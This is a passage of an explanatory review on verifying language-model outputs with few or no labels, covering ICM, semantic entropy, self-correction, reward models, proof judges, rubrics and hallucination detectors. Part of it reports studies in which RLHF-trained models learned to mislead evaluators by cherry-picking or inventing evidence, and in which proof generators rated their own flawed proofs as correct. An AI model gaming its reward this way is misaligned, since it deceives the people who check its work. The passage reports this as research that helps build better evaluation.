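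α × (sum over examples of log P(label | example, all other labelled examples)) − (number of contradictions).

The probabilities come from the model. The contradictions are simple ones that can be found without knowing the right answer, such as marking two different answers to the same problem as true. Without the contradiction term, marking everything "true" would score very well, because every label would be easy to predict.

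The weight α is usually 50, so contradictions have little effect on the score. By the formula, one contradictory pair lowers the score about as much as reducing the probability of a single label from 90% to 86%. Wen and colleagues found that maximising the score still left many contradictions, and added a separate step to remove them.

There are far too many possible sets of labels to try them all, so ICM builds one up gradually:

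1. It gives random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
2. It picks another example, or one it has already labelled, and gives it the label that the model finds most probable in light of the rest.
3. If this creates a contradiction, it tries the consistent alternatives and keeps the best.
4. It accepts the change if the score rises by some amount. If the score changes by Δ, zero or less, it accepts with probability exp(Δ/T), where T shrinks as the search goes on.

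The search accepts some bad changes early so that it doesn't get stuck. When Wen and colleagues made all the starting labels wrong, accuracy on one dataset fell only moderately. The model has already learned how the words "true" and "false" are used, which helps determine which group of statements is the true one, a question CCS leaves open.

Wen and colleagues then trained or prompted Llama 3 models with the resulting labels and compared them with models given labels from outside.

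| Task | Asked directly | CCS | ICM | Outside labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K: is this solution to a school mathematics problem correct? | 48% | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| TruthfulQA: is this answer true or a common misconception? | 60% | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Alpaca: which of two replies is more helpful and harmless? | 50% | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% |

The outside labels for GSM8K and TruthfulQA are true labels. For Alpaca, each is one annotator's opinion, and the test standard is a majority vote of four. On another task, guessing which of two blog posts a man had written, the people who might have supplied the labels were right 60% of the time, compared with 79.7% for ICM and 80.5% for a model given true labels.

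To show where ICM fails, Wen and colleagues invented a reader who prefers poems that mention the sun. ICM did no better than chance at predicting which of two poems this reader would prefer. Nothing in the poems or the model could have revealed the preference, but a few labels would have.

Wen and colleagues thought their results on the ordinary tasks looked too good to be true, so they reran the experiments on files without any labels. *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, 2026) has since found that much of the improvement over asking directly has little to do with coherence. Showing the model a few examples with *random* labels closed 53% to 93% of the gap between asking directly and prompting with true labels, presumably because the examples made the task clear. Feeding the model's own predictions back as examples, while removing contradictions,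 closed 83% to 100%.

A more serious problem with the TruthfulQA result is that, according to Shrivastava and colleagues, the experiment used the true labels to decide which answers had to get the same label. One question asks for the biggest city in Europe that doesn't host the national government. The method had to label London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg the same way because all four count as false. A model that is sure London is wrong then gets the other three right without having to judge them separately.

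They also had trouble reproducing the search. On Alpaca, the accuracy of the labels rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the search had finished. Without ground-truth labels, no one could have known to stop it at the peak.

### Misleading features and unbalanced data

Benchmarks like these may be easier than real uses because validity is the most noticeable difference between the examples, valid and invalid examples are about equally common, and every question has an answer. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) removed each advantage in turn. They tested CCS, related probes and the method of feeding predictions back as examples. This last method produces labels about as accurate as ICM's with much less computation.

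In one test, the prompt included a character who agreed with one of two solutions, chosen at random, and the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 points. Extra punctuation lowered accuracy by less than 5 points for most methods and a change of tense by less than 2, so the drop seems to depend on how much a feature stands out to the model. The methods failed more clearly on public statements that fact-checkers had rated. Although the question in the prompt was whether each statement was factually correct, the labels from nearly every method matched the statement's political leaning better than its accuracy.

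Unbalanced data caused problems in some cases but not others. Canavan and colleagues tested methods for ranking malicious computer commands above safe ones, using training sets in which 99% or 100% of the commands were safe. No method that used only unlabelled data ranked a random malicious command above a random safe one more than 75% of the time. On school mathematics, CCS got worse when all the training solutions were correct, as expected, but nobody seems to know why it did as well as before or better when they were all incorrect.

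The last test mixed mathematics with political claims that have no factual answer, such as what a government ought to do. A good method would give the political claims middling scores and only the mathematics high or low ones, so the mathematics would account for nearly all the variation in scores. It accounted for less than 60% with every unsupervised method, which means the methods were almost as confident about the political claims as about the mathematics.

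Canavan and colleagues could measure these failures because they had the correct answers, and they warn that in a real application the failures would go unnoticed. Combining many probes, or adding labelled data from an easier task, helped in some tests but not reliably.

### Asking the model, or asking it again

A simpler method is *self-evaluation*, in which the model is asked whether its own answer is true, and the probability it assigns to "false" serves as a suspicion score. Another method samples several answers to the same question and checks whether they agree, since an answer the model has learned should recur, while guesses should vary. Kalai's three wrong birthdays would fail this check because they all differ.

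*Semantic entropy* is a version of this check that ignores differences in wording. It sorts the sampled answers into groups with the same meaning and measures how spread out the answers are across the groups. In its simplest form, the entropy is −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ, where pₖ is the share of answers in group k. Suppose we ask a model for the capital of Australia five times. Three answers of Canberra and two of Sydney give an entropy of 0.97 bits, and five different cities give 2.32 bits. Five identical answers give zero whether they are all Canberra or all Sydney, so the method can catch guesses but not errors that the model makes every time.

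*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detectors on 17 datasets. Its measure, AUROC, is the chance that a random wrong answer gets a higher suspicion score than a random right one, so guessing gives 50%. GPT-4o-mini, another language model, marked answers as right or wrong by comparing them with reference answers. The table shows some of the scores for two of the tested models. The last row is SAPLMA, a probe trained on labelled answers.

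| Detector | Llama 3.1 8B: questions | Llama: mathematics | Llama: code | Qwen3 14B: questions | Qwen3: mathematics | Qwen3: code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence stated in words | 68.5 | 66.4 | 58.8 | 64.4 | 58.9 | 60.5 |
| Self-evaluation | 71.6 | 79.8 | 68.7 | 73.9 | 81.9 | 61.6 |
| Do other samples contradict the answer? | 73.7 | 81.0 | 55.4 | 62.9 | 61.1 | 62.5 |
| Semantic entropy | 62.5 | 50.9 | 66.6 | 58.7 | 61.6 | 57.0 |
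| CCS | 55.5 | 69.0 | 53.6 | 61.7 | 71.8 | 53.6 |
| Probe trained on labels | 81.0 | 83.3 | 71.2 | 74.0 | 77.2 | 61.6 |

No label-free detector does best in every case. For Llama, labels give a clear advantage on questions, but for Qwen3 14B, self-evaluation matches the labelled probe on questions and code and beats it on mathematics. Semantic entropy is close to chance on Llama's mathematics, perhaps because long worked solutions are hard to sort by meaning. A different way of comparing the same samples reaches 81% there. On code, even the labelled probe is mediocre.

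These scores probably overstate how well the detectors judge answers. Li and colleagues scored one main answer per question, so a detector can do well just by recognising hard questions, on which any answer is more likely to be wrong. Recognising hard questions helps in deciding when to distrust a model, but not in choosing between two answers to the same question, which training or selecting outputs requires.

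### Models that review their own answers

If a model can recognise its mistakes, it should be able to correct them. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, asked models to answer a question, review the answer and then answer again. After two rounds, GPT-4's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 95.5% to 89%. On multiple-choice questions about common sense, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 41.8%.

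Earlier studies had reported large gains, but they had used the true answers to decide when to stop. When Huang and colleagues did the same, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 75.8% to 89.7% on the same common-sense questions. Each question had five options, and the model got two more tries whenever it was wrong. Picking at random among the untried options would have raised accuracy to 87.9%, so almost all of the gain could have come from telling the model that its answer was wrong and letting it try again.

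Reviewing its answers is risky for a model that is usually right. If a is the model's accuracy, f is the share of wrong answers that a review fixes, and b is the share of right answers that it spoils, then accuracy changes by (1 − a)f − ab. At an accuracy of 95.5%, a review that fixes half of all errors lowers accuracy if it spoils more than 2.4% of the right answers.

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, found the same pattern with GPT-4 on number puzzles, graph colouring and planning. Results got worse in almost every domain when the model reviewed its own answers, largely because it rejected many valid solutions. Feedback from a real verifier made results much better, but most of that gain remained when the model got no feedback and kept answering the original question until the verifier accepted an answer.

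*Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) reports a more hopeful result, that self-correction works if the prompt is neutral and the model always picks its most probable output. Huang and colleagues had tried both conditions with GPT-4 Turbo on samples of 200 questions, and accuracy fell every time, though usually only slightly. The more hopeful paper gives no error bars. Neither experiment could have detected a small effect in a model that is already right nine times in ten.

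Current models often check their work in the middle of an answer, which differs from reviewing a finished one. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) reports that models often recovered from errors inserted into their reasoning, including some models with no special training in reasoning. However, an inserted error may be one that the model would never have made, and such errors are easier to notice than its own. Developers also train reasoning models largely with automatic checks, so any habit of checking that this training strengthens comes partly from a verifier. Davidson and colleagues found that extra reasoning did little to help GPT 5.4 with facts.

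### Whether judging is easier than producing

The hope that models can improve by reviewing themselves rests on the old observation that checking a solution to a search problem can be easier than finding one. A map with 20 regions and four colours has about a trillion possible colourings, and finding one in which no neighbours match can be hard, but checking a colouring requires looking at 54 borders at most. In 2025 the AI researcher Jason Wei drew on this asymmetry to predict that the easier it is to verify solutions to a task, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He called this prediction the "verifier's law".

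The alignment researcher John Wentworth argued in 2022 that the intuition that checking a solution is easier than producing one comes from a biased sample. Map colouring, for example, belongs to NP, a class of problems defined by having solutions that are easy to check. For program termination, as in Gold's setting, producing a valid example is easier than checking one, since anybody can write a program that halts but no procedure can tell whether an arbitrary program does.

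Wei's law and Wentworth's objection are compatible. The law predicts fast progress on tasks that have a good check, as has happened in mathematics and code, but it gives no reason to expect a model to judge well on tasks that lack one.

A problem's difficulty in theory also needn't match its difficulty for a language model. Stechly and colleagues chose puzzles whose solutions take very little computation to check, and GPT-4 still judged its own solutions badly. They argue that the theory is irrelevant if a model mostly retrieves answers that resemble ones it has seen. That seems too strong for a model that can reliably work through 54 borders one at a time, since it can run the check itself. But a prose proof with a subtle gap has no comparable list to work through, so judging it takes much of the understanding needed to write it.

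Measured gaps are mixed. *Mind the Gap* found that the gap, relative to the room left for improvement, grew with pretraining compute. But Davidson and colleagues' figures for GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro show almost no advantage for judging once we allow for lucky guesses. Some gaps don't involve judging. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, GPT-3.5 solved 76.7% of school mathematics problems with one answer and 88.2% with a majority vote of nine. Debate between copies of the model, also using nine responses, reached only 83%.

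### Errors that models share

Voting works when wrong answers differ from one another. Samples from one model share its misconceptions, and other models added to the vote often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random guesses among the three wrong options would match a third of the time. The more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

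Correlated errors make agreement between models weaker evidence that an answer is right, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If their errors are independent, they are both right on 64% of questions and agree on a wrong answer on about 1.3%, so about 2% of the answers they agree on are wrong. Now suppose their errors have a correlation of 0.56, the average that Hossain and colleagues measured for three leading models, and that they choose the same wrong answer in 60% of the cases where both are wrong. Then they agree on a wrong answer on nearly 8% of questions, and about 10% of the answers they agree on are wrong.

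The errors that remain after comparing two models' outputs are the ones other models are most likely to share, so a third or fourth vote removes fewer errors than the first comparison did.

### Labels that were there already

"Without labels" is rarely quite accurate for a trained model. T0, one of the six models Burns and colleagues tested, had already been trained on nine of their ten datasets, and they left it out of their averages. They first trained two of the other models on labelled examples of whether one sentence follows from another. Canavan and colleagues chose which layer to read by testing where CCS worked best on ordinary school mathematics, and that test also required labels. Even when a model has only been pretrained, its training data includes corrections from the web and quite possibly the benchmark itself.

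Wen and colleagues argue that leaked test answers are unlikely to explain their results, partly because the Llama models did little better than chance when asked directly. But a low score on direct questions is weak evidence that a model hasn't stored the answers, because Shrivastava and colleagues raised accuracy by about 10 points on GSM8K and 13 on TruthfulQA just by showing the model four examples with random labels. Wen and colleagues' better evidence comes from applying ICM to data for training a commercial assistant, which the model had not seen in pretraining.

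In that experiment, they used ICM to train a reward model without human labels. In Anthropic's first account of the work, based on the small model Claude 3.5 Haiku, this reward model outperformed one trained on high-quality human labels. With the stronger Claude 4 Sonnet and 5,000 pairs of replies, human labels gave better results on average. On two difficult test sets, most of the reward models scored close to chance, while the Sonnet model trained on 5,000 human labels reached 66%. Wen and colleagues expect unsupervised methods to do better than human labels once models are far better than people at the task, but in this comparison the advantage shifted to human labels with the stronger model.

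The amount of labelled data also matters. The close match between ICM and true labels came from training sets of about 2,000 examples. When Shrivastava and colleagues increased these to about 30,000 for school mathematics and Alpaca, models trained on the outside labels improved by about 10 points. Their label-free methods had nearly matched those models on the small sets, but on the larger sets they mostly stayed at the same level or fell to between 50% and 55%.

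## What labelled judgements teach, and how far they carry

What a model can learn from a label depends on the labeller's task. The labeller may choose the better of two answers, grade a proof, write a correct solution or check an answer against a list of requirements.

### Preferences between two answers

Most reward models learn from comparisons. The usual way to do this is the *Bradley-Terry model*, which gives each answer a score r and predicts that a rater will prefer answer A to answer B with probability

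P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

If the scores are equal, the prediction is 50%. If A's score is higher by 1, it is 73%, and if A's score is higher by 2, it is 88%. For each comparison, the loss is

−log P(preferred answer over the other one),

and training adjusts the scores to make the average loss as small as possible.

Both formulas use only the difference between the scores of two answers to the same question. Adding 10 to the score of every answer to one question therefore changes neither the predictions nor the loss. Suppose one question has a valid and an invalid answer, another has two invalid answers, and raters choose the better answer 88% of the time in both cases. Scores of 2 and 0 fit both questions, but scores of 7 and 5 fit the second equally well and would put both of its invalid answers above the valid answer to the first. More comparisons between answers to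 the same question would not reveal a score above which answers are valid.

In practice one network scores the answers to all questions, so high scores may still tend to go with valid answers, but the loss doesn't encourage this. A ranking is enough for choosing the best of several answers when at least one is valid, but it doesn't show whether all of them should be rejected. A preference shows only which of two answers is better. Unlike the pairs that Li and colleagues studied, the two answers may both be valid or both be invalid.

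Labels that mark single answers as valid or invalid supply a threshold. A judge trained on them predicts a probability p that an answer is valid, with a loss of −log p for valid answers and −log(1 − p) for invalid ones, so raising all the scores increases the loss on invalid answers. *Cross-Domain Hybrid OPD for Generalizable Search Agents* (2026) describes a system whose judges for mathematics, logic and science are trained to say yes or no to whether an answer matches a reference answer. For search tasks, the system uses a Bradley-Terry model trained on preferences.

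Raters can also prefer a convincing wrong answer to a right one. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how often people accepted wrong answers before and after a model was trained on human approval. One of their models, with 7 billion parameters, answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers. Its reward came from a reward model trained on preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers. After the training, human evaluators with three minutes per question approved 9.4 percentage points more of the answers, although the answers were hardly more accurate. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of wrong answers the evaluators accepted rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. A learned judge that predicted these evaluators perfectly would accept the same wrong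 answers.

The same study includes a programming task in which evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct. Their verdicts correlated at 0.63 with one another but only 0.49 with the results of a full set of tests. The correlation with whether the program passed the two simplest tests was higher than that, at 0.59, presumably because evaluators mostly wrote a few simple tests of their own. As with the panels of judges, the evaluators agreed partly because they took the same shortcut.

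These models were small by current standards, and evaluators with more time would probably have caught more errors. But the errors they missed had a pattern, because the question-answering model had learned to cherry-pick or invent evidence. A judge trained on the evaluators' approvals would learn to accept invented evidence, and more labels from the same evaluators would not correct this.

In Wen and colleagues' 2025 work on labelling without supervision, most reward models did little better than chance on difficult comparisons. Tests usually measure only whether a reward model picks the better of two answers, so even a perfect score would not show that it can tell a valid answer from the better of two invalid ones.

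### Experts' grades of proofs

A grade places an answer on a fixed scale, so a judge can learn from grades where validity begins. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek used grades to train a model that both writes and judges prose proofs. DeepSeek collected 17,503 problems from mathematics contests, had an earlier model of its own write proofs for them, and had mathematicians grade a sample of the proofs. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound proof with minor errors or missing details got 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed proof got 0.

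The judge read a problem and a proof, without a reference solution, and wrote an analysis of any flaws followed by its own score. If the expert's score was s and the judge's was s′, the judge's reward was

1 − |s′ − s|,

provided that it kept to the required format. This formula makes 0.5 a safe guess. Suppose a judge thinks that a proof has a 40% chance of deserving 1, a 20% chance of deserving 0.5 and a 40% chance of deserving 0. A score of 0.5 then earns 0.6 on average, while a score of 0 or 1 earns 0.5. A score of 0.5 can therefore mean that the proof has minor errors or that the judge is unsure.

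Shao and colleagues were more concerned that a judge could earn the full reward by inventing flaws. If a proof deserves 0.5 because it omits a case, a judge that gives it 0.5 for an imaginary division by zero earns the same reward as one that notices the missing case. So the experts also graded the judge's analyses on whether the reported flaws existed and justified the score. Shao and colleagues trained a second judge on these grades and multiplied the first judge's reward by the second judge's rating.

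With the extra labels, the average quality of the first judge's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, but its scores were no more accurate than before. The second judge also supplied the quality ratings, and the first judge had been trained to get high ratings from it, so some of the rise may reflect the second judge's biases.

The next step was to train a model to write proofs, with the judge's score as its reward. When this generator had to write a proof and assess it in the same answer, it tended to call the proof correct even if the judge could easily find flaws. Shao and colleagues therefore added the self-assessment to the reward:

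0.76 × (judge's score for the proof) + 0.24 × (accuracy of the self-assessment) × (quality of its analysis).

A generator that writes a worthless proof can score 0.24 if it rates the proof as worthless, but it scores 0 if it rates the proof as perfect. A sound proof with an accurate self-assessment scores 1. A self-assessment counts as accurate if it agrees with the judge, so the generator also learns to repeat the judge's mistakes.

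As the generator improved, its errors became harder to find, and grading them took experts longer. Shao and colleagues gradually automated the work:

1. The judge analyses each new proof several times.
2. Whenever an analysis reports a flaw, the system checks several times whether the flaw is real and goes by the majority.
3. If enough of the analyses with the lowest score survive this check, the proof gets that score. If the checks confirm no flaw at all, it gets 1. The system discards the remaining proofs or sends them to experts.

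In the last two rounds of training, these automatic labels replaced the experts entirely. Shao and colleagues report that the labels agreed well with expert judgement in quality checks.

Repeating the analysis helps with flaws that the judge sometimes detects. If a single analysis has a 10% chance of catching a flaw, 16 independent analyses all miss it 19% of the time, and 64 all miss it only about 0.1% of the time. But if the judge never detects a flaw, more analyses don't help, and the flawed proof enters the next round of training with a label of 1. These label errors are systematic, like those of the checker that rejected an unusual notation.

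Experts graded the final model's contest proofs. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate contest in which the best human scored 90. To find these proofs, the system kept a pool of candidates for each problem and revised the best ones for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 of its analyses. This kind of search gives the judge many chances to accept a flawed proof, so the fact that experts accepted so many of the proofs it chose is good evidence that it judges well. However, the three contests they graded had only 24 problems in total.

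Other results in the paper are weaker evidence because DeepSeek's own judge scored them. In one comparison, DeepSeekMath-V2 beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 in-house problems, but those two models had not been trained to score well with that judge. Another test measured how much proofs improve with revision.

### Judges that learn from reference solutions

Many problems come with a worked solution, which can replace an expert's grades. A model that can't find the mistake in an attempt may find it by comparing the attempt with a correct solution. In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, Wu and Raghunathan (2026) used this to train judges.

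One method uses two copies of the same model, a teacher and a student. Both receive a problem and an attempt at it, but only the teacher receives the reference solution. The student writes a verdict and an explanation, and training moves its probabilities for each next piece of text towards the teacher's. Training also rewards verdicts that correctly state whether the attempt reached the right answer. After training, the student judges attempts at new problems without a reference solution.

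Wu and Raghunathan tested the judge in a loop. A generator writes a solution, and the judge either accepts it or explains what is wrong so that the generator can try again, for up to 20 rounds. Both models started as Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model. The table gives the share of science problems solved. In preliminary trials, the generator solved the "hard" problems less than 20% of the time and never solved the "hardest" ones.

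| | Hardest problems | Hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no judge | 1.5% | 11.5% |
| Qwen3-8B with untrained judge | 2.1% | 11.4% |
| Qwen3-8B with trained judge | 21.0% | 42.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, no judge | 8.9% | 25.1% |

The gains in mathematics were smaller. The generator solved 27.4% of the hard problems with the trained judge, compared with 20.6% with an untrained one. It solved only 5.5% of the hardest problems, though the much larger Qwen3-32B solved just 2.7% without a judge.

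Simpler uses of the same reference solutions helped much less. Training the judge only on whether its verdicts were right helped slightly. Training it to copy the teacher's explanations did not help at all, perhaps because the judge then never practised continuing its own text. Right-or-wrong labels alone therefore seem to be a poor way to teach a model to locate mistakes, at least with this amount of training.

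Some of the improvement might come just from learning that an answer was wrong, as in Huang and colleagues' experiment. Wu and Raghunathan checked for this by giving the generator true verdicts in every condition and changing only the comments. On the hard mathematics problems, comments from an untrained judge raised the generator's score by 5.2 points over a bare "incorrect", and comments from the trained judge added another 3.2. The comments therefore helped beyond the verdict itself, but the experiment was on mathematics, so it can't show how much of the larger gain in science came from them.

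Training with the judge's comments can also improve the generator's answers when the judge is no longer present. Wu and Raghunathan took a generator that had stopped improving under RLVR and trained it further inside the loop, rewarding correct final answers. Without the judge, its first-attempt accuracy on the hard mathematics problems rose from 36.7% to 47.7%, whereas the same amount of extra ordinary training had no effect. Most of this gain did not depend on a well-trained judge. On hard and hardest problems together, a generator trained on its own comments reached 29.8% on first attempts, compared with 31.2% for one trained on the trained judge's comments. After 20 rounds of revision, the difference was larger, 39.4% against 43.3%.

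### Known answers in "verifier-free" training

Some methods described as needing no verifier still require a reference answer. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents one called VeriFree. In ordinary RLVR, the model writes reasoning and an answer, and a checker compares that answer with the reference answer. VeriFree keeps the reasoning, replaces the model's answer with the reference answer, and uses the probability the model assigns to the reference answer as the reward.

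If only one string counts as correct, the two rewards have the same average:

E[1 if y = y*, otherwise 0] = P(y* | question, z).

Suppose the model would answer correctly 70% of the time after one line of reasoning and 10% of the time after another. RLVR gives each a reward of 1 or 0, depending on whether the answer the model writes is correct. VeriFree gives them 0.7 and 0.1 directly, so its training signal is less noisy. On a broad test of academic questions, a small Qwen3 model rose from 33.3% to 46.9% with VeriFree and to 47.0% with a learned checker. VeriFree removes the procedure for comparing two answers, but every training question still has a reference answer as its label.

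Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, propose a similar method, JEPO, for what they call unverifiable data. They use this term for data with a known answer that no simple automatic procedure can compare with the model's, such as a complete proof. JEPO rewards a line of reasoning by the logarithm of the probability it gives to the reference answer. It relies on Jensen's inequality, which implies that

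log of the average probability ≥ average of the log probabilities.

In the example with 0.7 and 0.1, the left side is log 0.4, or −0.92, and the right side is −1.33. JEPO raises the right side to raise the left. Averaging over more samples before taking the logarithm brings the two sides closer together.

This reward has a weakness for proofs, because a theorem can have many sound proofs and a model that is heading for a different one will give the reference proof a low probability. Tang and colleagues' test on proofs has the same limitation. It measured the probability the trained model gave the reference proofs, so a model could score better without writing more valid proofs. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Native Reasoning Models*, also train on what they call unverifiable data by rewarding reasoning that makes the known answer more likely.

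These methods help with a question that nobody has answered only through what the model learns from questions that do have answers. The same is true of Wu and Raghunathan's judge, but their judge gives a verdict on the new answer, while VeriFree and JEPO only train the model that produces it.

### Rubrics as many small labels

A rubric divides the question of whether an output is valid into smaller questions. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RLAC*, define it as a set of properties that the output should have, each of which can be checked. For a biography, one of these might be that the year of birth is right, and for a program, that it can handle an empty input. The output counts as correct only if it has every property:

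valid = (property 1 holds) × (property 2 holds) × … × (last property holds),

where each bracket is 1 or 0.

The labels then show which parts of an invalid output failed, not only that it is wrong. But the list of properties for a program can be endless, and checking every claim in a biography takes a lot of work. Wu and colleagues note that the product is 1 exactly when its smallest factor is 1, so checking the property most likely to fail is enough. They train a critic to find it. The critic identifies one likely error, and an outside tool checks it. If the error is real, the critic gets a reward. Otherwise, the generator gets the reward.

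In one experiment, Qwen3-8B wrote eight-sentence biographies, and the outside tool checked their claims against Wikipedia. The table compares the critic with two other training methods.

| Training method | Correct facts per biography | Incorrect facts | Share correct | Calls to the fact checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 | 12.0 | 65.3% | – |
| Preference reward model | 23.3 | 8.9 | 72.3% | – |
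| Check every fact | 25.1 | 3.8 | 86.7% | 438,949 |
| Check the critic's choice | 24.3 | 3.0 | 88.9% | 76,800 |

The preference reward model did much worse than either method that used labels for individual facts. With four-sentence biographies, it lowered the share of correct facts from 69.6% to 65.4%. When a smaller model wrote the four-sentence biographies, training against the reward model added about four correct facts and two incorrect ones. This is consistent with a reward model that scores detailed text highly but barely distinguishes true details from false ones, though another reward model might have done better.

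A model can get most facts right and still rarely produce a valid output, as Wu and colleagues define validity. A biography with 27 facts, each with an independent 88.9% chance of being right, would be free of errors only about 4% of the time.

Rubrics also need a way to check each item. Here, Wikipedia was used to check facts, and the programming experiments ran the code on the critic's test. An item such as "the argument is convincing" needs a person or a learned judge to decide, with the same problems as before. A rubric can also leave out what matters, so passing every item is weaker evidence that an output is valid than failing one is that it is invalid. A model trained on the items may also learn to satisfy them and nothing else.

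### From easy problems to hard ones

People can label the problems they can settle, but they most need a judge for the ones they can't. Labels on the easier problems may not determine which rule the judge learns. One judge might check each step of a solution, while another solves the problem itself and compares answers. They give the same verdicts on problems both can solve, so no number of labels on such problems will favour the judge that checks steps. On problems neither can solve, the judge that compares answers has no reliable answer of its own to use. *Variation in Verification* found signs of judging by comparison in its worse-than-chance results.

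The experiments on trained judges don't test this transfer cleanly. Wu and Raghunathan trained their judge on both the hard and the hardest problems, then tested it on new problems of the same two kinds. DeepSeek's experts graded proofs from an early generator, and the judge later worked on better proofs whose errors were harder to spot. But by then the judge had also trained on its own automatic labels for such proofs, so its success reflects both transfer from the experts' labels and the effect of repeated checking. Canavan and colleagues added labels from easier tasks to their label-free methods, but this improved the results only some of the time.

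A cleaner experiment would train one judge on easy problems and another on hard ones, then compare them on the same hard problems, though someone would still have to know the answers to the hard ones.

### From weak supervisors to strong models

The labeller may also know less than the model that learns from the labels. AI safety researchers study this by having a weak model label examples for a stronger one. They measure success by the share of the gap that the strong model recovers:

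(strong model with weak labels − weak model) / (strong model with correct labels − weak model).

For example, if the weak model is right 60% of the time and the strong model would reach 90% with correct labels, a strong model that recovers a quarter of the gap is right 67.5% of the time.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports an experiment of this kind from April 2026, in which agents based on Claude looked for better training methods. Two human researchers had recovered about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents recovered 97%, using 800 hours of work in total and about $18,000 of computing. In the example above, these results would correspond to 66.9% and 89.1% respectively. The experiment shows that mistakes in weak labels need not limit the student. Noisy labels can average out, and a strong model may already have learned the relevant distinction, so that the labels only need to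 indicate which one to use.

However, the methods did not transfer cleanly to Anthropic's production models. The score also requires correct labels, so anyone who uses it to choose between training methods is relying on those labels, even if the strong model never trains on them. On a task without known answers, nobody could tell which of the agents' many ideas had worked.

Wu and Raghunathan found that small judges can also help larger generators. With a trained judge of 4 billion parameters, their 8-billion-parameter generator solved 26.4% of the hard mathematics problems, nearly as many as with a trained judge of its own size. With a trained judge of 1.7 billion parameters, it solved 21.7%, about the same as with an untrained judge of 8 billion. These judges were weak, but their training labels came from correct solutions, so the result leaves open how good a supervisor has to be.

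### From one dataset to another

A judge can do well on its own dataset by learning something that merely correlates with validity there. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, found this in detectors that read a model's activations. The detectors' main dataset, RAGTruth, contains answers to questions, summaries, and texts written from structured data. Its labels mark responses that the prompt's material doesn't support.

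ReDeEP, among the best published hallucination detectors, got much of its overall score from distinguishing between tasks. For Llama 2 7B, 86% of the texts written from data contained hallucinations, compared with 52% of the answers and 46% of the summaries. Dubanowska and colleagues therefore tried a rule that flags every text written from data and nothing else. It scored 71.2% on AUROC, where guessing gives 50%, and ReDeEP scored 73.2%. Within the three tasks, ReDeEP scored 63.6% on answers, 57.7% on summaries and 39.5%, worse than guessing, on texts written from data.

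They then moved detectors that had been fitted to RAGTruth to SQuAD, a collection of questions about short passages.

| Detector | RAGTruth | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 79.5% | 51.4% |
| Random forest | 69.9% | 50.3% |
| SAPLMA | 74.9% | 55.2% |
| ReDeEP | 73.2% | 51.6% |

All of them fell close to chance. Detectors trained on one of RAGTruth's tasks also mostly did little better than chance on the other two.

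Probes trained on labels can generalize further than this, as most of those in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* did. Short statements that are plainly true or false differ in fewer ways than long responses do, so a probe has fewer misleading patterns to learn. Llama 2 is also old, and later models may represent these errors more clearly. But a score on held-out examples from the same dataset would have revealed none of these failures. Trying the simple rule based on the type of task would have given a warning with almost no effort.

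### From checkable fields to the rest

Automatic checks have made mathematics and code the easiest fields to train on. If models trained there also improved at writing, advice or choosing research questions, the lack of a verifier in those fields would matter less. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) measured some of this transfer in *Where and What to Reward*. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B on 5,000 prompts each, separately varying the kind of prompt and the source of the reward. The reward came either from a check against a reference answer or from a preference reward model without access to the reference answer. The last column gives the win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of open-ended conversation in which another language model compares answers.

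| Prompts | Reward | Mathematics (MATH500) | Conversation (AlpacaEval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 71.6% | 4.3% |
| Mathematics | Check | 79.8% | 29.9% |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8% | 34.3% |
| Questions from many fields | Check | 77.6% | 35.1% |
| Questions from many fields | Reward model | 78.6% | 47.8% |
| Conversation | Reward model | 79.2% | 61.2% |

Training on checked mathematics improved conversation considerably. Some of that improvement may have come from learning to give a complete reply, since the starting model had only been pretrained. The improvement levelled off far below what the reward model achieved with conversational prompts. Another model, trained with checks on 46 times as many questions from many fields, didn't close the gap, reaching only 30.3%.

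In the other direction, training on conversations scored by the reward model seems to improve Qwen3's mathematics almost as much as training on scored solutions to mathematics problems. The reward model's judgement of the solutions therefore can't be the main cause of the improvement. More likely, either kind of training brings out abilities that Qwen3 acquired in pretraining. Like the success of the Qwen model trained on partly reversed rewards, this suggests that gains in a model's own answers are weak evidence of the judge's quality.

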